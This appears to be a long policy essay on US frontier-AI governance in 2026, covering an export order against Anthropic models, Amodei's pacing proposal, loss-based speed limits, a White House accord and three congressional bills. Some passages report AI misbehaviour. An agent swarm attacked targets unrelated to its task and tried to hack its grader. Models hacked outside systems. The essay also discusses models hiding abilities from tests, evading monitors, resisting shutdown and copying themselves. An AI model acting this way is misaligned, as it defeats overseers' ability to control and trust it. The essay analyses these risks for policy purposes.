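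By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to government testing, and report serious bypasses quickly. Lutnick wrote that he might reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), which in effect made the company's voluntary promises conditions for selling its product.

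### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

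Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the order against Anthropic, and critics of different political leanings concluded that the voluntary framework was no longer voluntary. On the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary system of prior approval.

Adam Conner, vice-president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, developed this argument most fully. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he objects that the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without a statute or published rules. An administration could secretly give one political party early access before an election, or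 hold back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great deal for international oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to models on its market. If Washington forbade such sharing, a company might be unable to obey both US and EU law.

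"Licensing" may be too generous a word, because a licence normally protects its holder. If Reuters's source is right, Anthropic submitted Fable 5 for testing, received approval and lost the model three days after releasing it. The opposite view is that officials improvised in an emergency and then settled into a routine. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit group, took the end of the restrictions as a sign that a process for American models now existed.

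Kessler's remarks in July, before Conner wrote either article, are the closest thing to a government reply. He described the June executive order as the current framework and expected more rules to follow. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out. That answer supports Conner's reading, since participation is hardly voluntary if declining risks export controls.

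The agencies' deadline for the framework was 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but declined to publish it. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that senators including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner wrote on 3 August to demand answers. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote his Lawfare article. Officials have a fair reason to keep the test secret, because developers could train models to pass it and adversaries could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. That reason doesn't apply to a company's right of appeal or to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says were also unpublished.

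### How far the power reached

The order could stop a release faster than anything in the EU, California or New York laws. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the 2018 Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. The fine is no larger than California's, but company revenue can't spare executives from prison. Violations were also easy to detect as long as Anthropic shut out everyone, since anybody could check, as Willison did. If the company had kept serving Americans, inspectors would have had to find out who each user was.

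Lutnick's order restricted the distribution of two finished models but not the training of new ones. Anthropic's American staff could legally keep using both models and building their successors. But the order affected work inside the company by shutting out foreign researchers, on whom frontier companies depend heavily. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaws that worry the government.

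The Californian company that trains a model to do AI research and uses it only internally could avoid a similar export order by giving only American citizens and permanent residents access to the model. The June framework would not constrain the company either, even if it took part. The government gets its 30 days of access before a release, and this company never plans one. The NSA's test measures hacking ability rather than the ability to design a more capable successor.

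The order also depended on Anthropic being an American company that ran its models on servers it controlled. Lutnick could threaten its executives with prison, and they could switch the models off. He had no such power over Moonshot's staff in Beijing or over downloaded copies of open-weight models.

Shutting down American models may also push customers towards Chinese ones, as an article in Lawfare argued. It noted that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The figures show that many customers already had alternatives to American models. But they are weak evidence of the nineteen-day shutdown's effect, because the rise began long before the order and OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily.

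## The companies' plan to slow down and the White House accord

The export order could take a finished model off the market, but Anthropic could still train the next one. Two months after a security failure at a rival company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the most detailed plan to slow down training.

### The Hugging Face incident

The failure was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm also tried to hack the program that graded its performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

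Amodei took the incident as a warning because the agents' aims had gone wrong and their skills will improve. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that training can produce agents that work together against their developer's wishes, but the break-in was too small to confirm his forecast of when a swarm could do such damage.

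He was also worried about how fast AI is advancing. He writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

These two concerns changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. Studying them for such faults would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies made a similar appeal in July, calling for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

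### Amodei's three steps

Amodei calls his plan "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei first wants each company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Evaluators could fill the largest gap in the EU and state laws by monitoring a company's work on models it never releases.

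The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks the steps can overlap and that some may be much harder than others. Anthropic committed to the first step, which needed no other company's consent.

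On 30 November Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The EU already requires versions of the first two. The speed limit would be new, because neither the EU nor the two American states restrict how fast a company may improve its models.

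Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he would support only a verifiable global pause that includes China. In the meantime, he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a US-China incident hotline.

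### What the companies have done since

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably to the September essay. Trump did not, so any slowing since then has been voluntary.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and plans to bring in several organisations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what high access can reveal. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and also investigated the Hugging Face incident, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

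Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern in a race, but without the details outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. One advantage of a legal requirement over a private arrangement is that a government inspector could read the full version in confidence.

Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff away from work that advances the frontier. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to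 improve future ones.

Six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Investors also did not treat the delay as a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't slow model training, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

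### How to measure a speed limit

A legal limit on the pace of AI development needs a measure that inspectors can check. The EU, California and New York all use training compute, but it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in the California and New York laws. Those laws may therefore miss some of the models they were meant to cover. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pretraining overlook progress made in other ways.

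Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different number in November: pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of one. Developers then test it on text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it one half has a loss of 0.69. Researchers often state the same result as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens, and the second has a perplexity of 2.

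Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why loss alone would not work.

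A change in the pace of AI progress does show up in pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, it would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the newest model's loss, compared with less than four months at the new rate.

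The trouble is that companies can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

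A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A cap on loss would push companies to rely more on that stage, which has its own safety problems. Reinforcement learning also makes Anthropic's delay somewhat less effective, because the company can still use it to improve existing models while pretraining is postponed.

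*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could manipulate its model's measured loss. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is the model's loss on any text containing a Z. The model would get the worst possible score, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data.

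A second weakness is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. A company could use these methods all at once when the limit ended, or thieves could pass them to a rival. Pachocki also did not specify who would judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because even a temporary delay would give more time and companies could improve the standard later.

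According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind such a capability score. It places many different tests on one scale by giving each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D. A model's expected result is

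score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If its ability rises by 2 points, it scores 88 per cent, and after another 2 points 98 per cent. The next 2 points add less than 2 percentage points, so small errors in the test can hide a large gain in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the scale to show that progress nearly doubled its pace from April 2024, but the method needs a steady supply of harder tests. The supply is a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

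Tests of whether a model can evade monitors come closer to measuring the actual danger, but a model that recognises the test might hide its ability, so inspectors still have to find out whether a model that fails was unable to evade the monitor or did not try. A company in a race might also be slow to look for this ability.

The third measure addresses recursive self-improvement directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The share is easy to misread because equal increases in it can have very different effects on the speed of research. If AI did a fraction s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. An increase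 from 20 to 25 per cent would raise the speed only from 1.25 to 1.33 times normal, but an increase from 90 to 95 per cent would raise it from 10 to 20 times. A limit on the share would therefore have to be very precise at high values, where small increases change the speed most, and companies could shift the figure by redefining what counts as a task.

A waiting period such as Anthropic's 14 days is simpler to check, because inspectors mainly need dates and usage records. If a company needs four months to build each new generation of models, the wait slows it by about a tenth. If AI shortened that to two weeks, the wait would halve the company's speed. No company could get through more than 26 generations a year, however quickly it built them. The rule therefore slows companies by a larger proportion as self-improvement speeds up. It could fail if a company updated one model continuously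 and never declared it new.

Publishing these measurements also has a drawback, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer precautions when they know where their rivals stand. The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic don't show which company is ahead, since each uses its own test data and units. A limit on all companies would require measuring them on the same scale, and publishing the results would show each company how far behind it was. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing only whether each company had kept to the limit.

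### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, Trump brought six companies together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

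1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

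Most of this is ordinary risk management, and it addresses a weakness at the companies. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. With all four layers in place, such a warning could reach directors by a route that executives don't control.

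But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements, so an auditor whom the board ignores has no regulator to turn to under its terms. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee his company. Regulators or investors might sue a company that lied about its controls, but the suit would be over the deception rather than over building something dangerous.

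The accord applies only to its signatories, so it does not cover any Chinese developers or start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence. Its four layers do not limit how fast the signatories may develop AI. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. According to the text, the measures may eventually become laws or regulations.

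### Why antitrust law could block a slowdown

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on a slower pace, they could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Cartels usually restrict output to keep prices high, and a prosecutor would see an agreement among rivals to postpone better models as similar. Companies face fines of up to $100 million and executives up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

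A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A shared safety test would be easier to defend, because courts often allow industry standards that don't suppress competition. A limit on capabilities would be harder to defend than a safety test but easier than a ban on price competition.

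In terms of the earlier game, antitrust law penalizes the outcome in which both developers agree to hold back, but it doesn't stop one developer from holding back alone. This makes Pachocki's approach attractive, since each company would adopt the limit individually. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct, and a public invitation to rivals followed by matching limits might be enough to start a lawsuit.

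The government could remove the antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, although this would not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve certain voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also write an exemption. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. That support is hard to get from a president who wants American companies to press ahead.

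### Should anyone believe the companies?

According to Nolan, Anthropic faces mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The company warns about a technology it is racing to build. In its share prospectus, it described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. In February 2026, it had also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which required it to stop training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards.

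Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, which is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. The position is coherent, but it makes the company's promises weakest when competition is fiercest. Amodei adds that a leading company can raise other companies' standards, because rivals copy the safety practices that attract good staff. The spread of embedded evaluators from his essay to the accord gives this some support, but there is much less evidence that rivals also copy delays.

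In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a broader complaint about self-interest. Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. OpenAI later postponed its own listing. Karpf also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's later proposal to write evaluators into law partly answers this objection, if Congress adds the penalties.

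Whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends on its design. Suppose the leader has a capability score of 160 and its rival 150. If the law lets each gain 10 points a year, the leader stays ahead indefinitely. If the law instead caps scores at 165, the leader has to stop first and the rival can catch up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which fits the first design better than the second.

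Other critics think the plan is too modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei replies that the right choices can make the risks very small without a halt. They disagree largely about how long it will take to solve alignment, which nobody can yet measure.

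Lifland's approach and the last of Amodei's three steps both depend on an agreement with China. The choice between limiting the rate of progress and capping its level matters even more in such an agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, as equal limits on the rate of progress would.

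## Bills in the US Congress, from a ban to court-ordered blocks

Congress could make a slowdown compulsory, and by October 2026 its members had three different bills to work from. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and stop most frontier training until a new department has written rules. A bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. Anthropic privately drafted a third bill, under which only a federal court could block a model. None has become law, and any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

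### The Sanders and Casar ban

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

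The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example passes that figure in under three days, so the pause would stop practically every new frontier model. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a long time, because the department would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it would regulate. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but the government built it from 22 existing agencies.

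After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials would monitor systems throughout and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence they found.

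Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face dissolution, a "corporate death penalty". These penalties are a far stronger deterrent than the fines in the EU and the states. For a company worth $1 trillion, even a 2 per cent chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $20 billion, more than the EU's maximum fine for Alphabet.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some groups that worry about superintelligence also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

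### The FRONTIER Act

Many safety advocates prefer the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists five sponsors, three of them Republicans. In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later stages such as reinforcement learning. Any company that trains such a model must publish a safety report with each release and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, a case California's law does not cover.

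Larger companies have more duties. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an auditor every year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also admit a licensed evaluator. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said in a statement that tying the duties to spending spares smaller companies red tape. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so Safe Superintelligence could spend any amount and avoid these extra duties as long as it had almost no revenue.

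To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It sees the unredacted records of the company it assesses and reports at least every six months. It loses its licence if the models it assessed turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes this arrangement because evaluators can change their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards. Fathom, which helped develop the idea, makes the same argument. The threat of losing its licence is the main check on an evaluator, because victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

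Evaluators would judge whether a company has taken enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that standard, a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage would be acceptable if the expected benefits exceed $10 billion. The company would collect part of those benefits, while other people would suffer most of the damage.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The potential damage must be on the scale set in California's law, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a material risk can be present long before any harm is close, so a Secretary could read the power broadly.

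The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days and justify the order with evidence. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until the final order is issued, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A shutdown as long as Fable 5's nineteen days could therefore begin and end before a judge examined the evidence.

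An emergency order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not transfer the dangerous abilities to a new model under another name. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. That maximum is about twice what the company would waste by leaving the cluster of 100,000 chips idle, since renting it costs about $4.8 million a day. Executives who wilfully disobeyed could also go to prison for up to ten years.

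No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some improvised orders, but an administration could still give a different reason, as Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence.

The most serious gap is the compute threshold. The Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however dangerous it was. A Commerce official would have to review the threshold every two years and consider improvements in training methods, but could only raise it, even though such improvements are a reason to lower it. If they halve the computation needed, a model that used to take 1.5 × 10^26 operations would take 0.75 × 10^26 and no longer be covered. LawAI, a legal research institute, supports compute thresholds because regulators can measure compute, but it warned in comments on a Californian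 policy report that a law that isn't updated may soon fail to cover its intended targets.

### Anthropic's confidential draft

On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by petitioning a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

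In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that nothing requires the judge to consider the harm of not blocking a dangerous model.

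Evaluators would register with the department but certify their own competence. Companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Companies would also hire their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but with the important difference that those evaluators would need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Strict auditors would lose customers to lax ones, and the department couldn't punish the lax ones by revoking a licence.

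Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws. Hashim reports that the draft goes further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording of the override "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Cimino explained that lawmakers had wanted to see Anthropic's existing proposals as a bill, and that the company was still working out whether it could turn newer ideas about pacing into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and replies that circulating a bill shows what a company is willing to settle for. Amodei's own proposals for pacing go well beyond the draft. Hashim, otherwise a harsh critic, prefers Anthropic's text to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment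 failures and the risks of automated AI research.

The three texts differ most in who can stop a model and when:

| | Sanders and Casar | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | New AI department | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge |
| **When** | Before development and before release | When the Secretary finds an imminent risk | When the department proves an imminent risk |
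| **Who has to make the case** | The company | The Secretary | The department |
| **Who checks the company** | Government officials | Licensed evaluators | Self-certified evaluators |
| **Status** | Introduced in September 2026 | Introduced in July 2026, in committee | Never introduced |

### Would the ban cover a model from 2026?

Suppose a model has proved famous mathematical conjectures but completes only 40 of 100 paid freelance projects to a professional standard. The best models of 2026 have roughly this mix of strengths and weaknesses. Whether the ban covers such a model depends partly on which humans the model has to match.

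Most people could not complete most of those projects either, because they aren't trained animators, architects or programmers. The model does well almost everywhere compared with an average adult, but fails more often than it succeeds when judged against a professional in each field. Even then, 40 per cent of projects might count as "a broad range".

The wording matters just as much. Stan reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Matching a professional isn't beating one, and 40 per cent isn't most. The two versions would therefore give different answers for the same model:

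| Compared with | "Match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of tasks | Beat humans in most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **An average adult** | Yes | Probably |
| **A professional in each field** | Arguable | No, judging by the freelance projects |
| **The best person in each field** | Probably not | No |

"Most tasks" also depends on which tasks the tester counts. Suppose the model does better than the people it is compared with on 95 per cent of exam problems and 40 per cent of projects. It would then win 135 times out of 200, or 68 per cent, on a test with 100 problems and 100 projects, but only 455 times out of 1,000, or 46 per cent, on a test with 100 problems and 900 projects. The ban would cover the model under the first test but not the second. Congress could write a fixed list of tasks into the law, but companies could then train their models to do badly on some of them.

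Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, but neither version requires that. The "match or exceed" version is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals human reasoning. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. He had a commercial reason to praise it, but if he was right, the sponsors' summary arguably described a product already on the market.

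The definition based on disempowering humanity avoids counting tasks but is harder to test, because nobody can safely let a model try. Evaluators would have to rely on partial evidence, such as whether a model can hack networks, manipulate people and evade monitors. "Undermining the U.S. government" is also a much lower threshold than disempowering humanity, so a model that could break into one federal agency might qualify.

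Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These characteristics are easier to test for than superintelligence itself, and regulators could act on them before a system became superintelligent. But a ban on every system that can deceive people would be very broad, since it would cover a poker program that bluffs. The department would need to specify how much deception counts and in what setting.

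### Who decides, and when

After the pause, the new department would decide which systems to approve, with advice from a board of independent experts. If prosecutors sought a prison sentence, a jury would normally have to find beyond a reasonable doubt that the system met the definition. The Constitution also requires a criminal law to give fair warning of what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as too vague, partly because judges had to guess how much risk a crime ordinarily involved. A developer facing 20 years in prison could similarly argue that "a broad range of domains or tasks" is too vague.

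A vague definition also weakens deterrence, as false accusations did in the earlier game. If officials can't tell which systems meet the definition, they may accuse compliant developers almost as often as violators. Complying then does little to protect a company from accusation, so even a huge penalty may not deter violations. The compute limit in the pause avoids this problem, because a company knows roughly how many operations it plans to use.

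A ban on development also requires someone to judge a system before it exists. Plans and early measurements are a poor basis for this, because measures such as pretraining loss can fail to reflect large differences in capability. Software and tools can also add abilities after training, so a developer might not know what its model could "easily" become.

Officials could instead require tests at fixed points during training and stop the run if a precursor appeared. This is more practical than predicting the final result, but it depends on good tests and on models that don't hide their abilities. An advocate of licensed evaluators argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the science is nowhere near ready for serious oversight. If the first convincing test came after training, the forbidden system would already exist, and destroying it would mean finding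 every copy, including any stolen ones.

### Approval in advance or proof in court

The case for requiring approval in advance is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. The company knows most about its model, so it should have to show that the model is safe, as a drug maker does before selling a medicine. Casar argues that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". A drug maker can test a medicine on a few volunteers, but a model might be dangerous as soon as it can act on its own. That is a reason to require approval before development as well as before release.

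Opponents fear what officials would do with the power. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, warns that advance approval would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators. Large companies can handle months of paperwork more easily than smaller rivals. Industry complained even about the auditing in an earlier draft of the Obernolte and Trahan bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

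Requiring the government to prove its case in court protects companies from a government that wants to punish them or favour a competitor. Anthropic had good reason to want this after Lutnick's order, for which he published no evidence. A judge would make the government show its evidence and let the company respond. But the company holds the most useful evidence, and a danger may become provable only when it is too late to contain. An agent that has already copied itself onto other computers poses an imminent risk, but a court order to its developer will not remove those copies.

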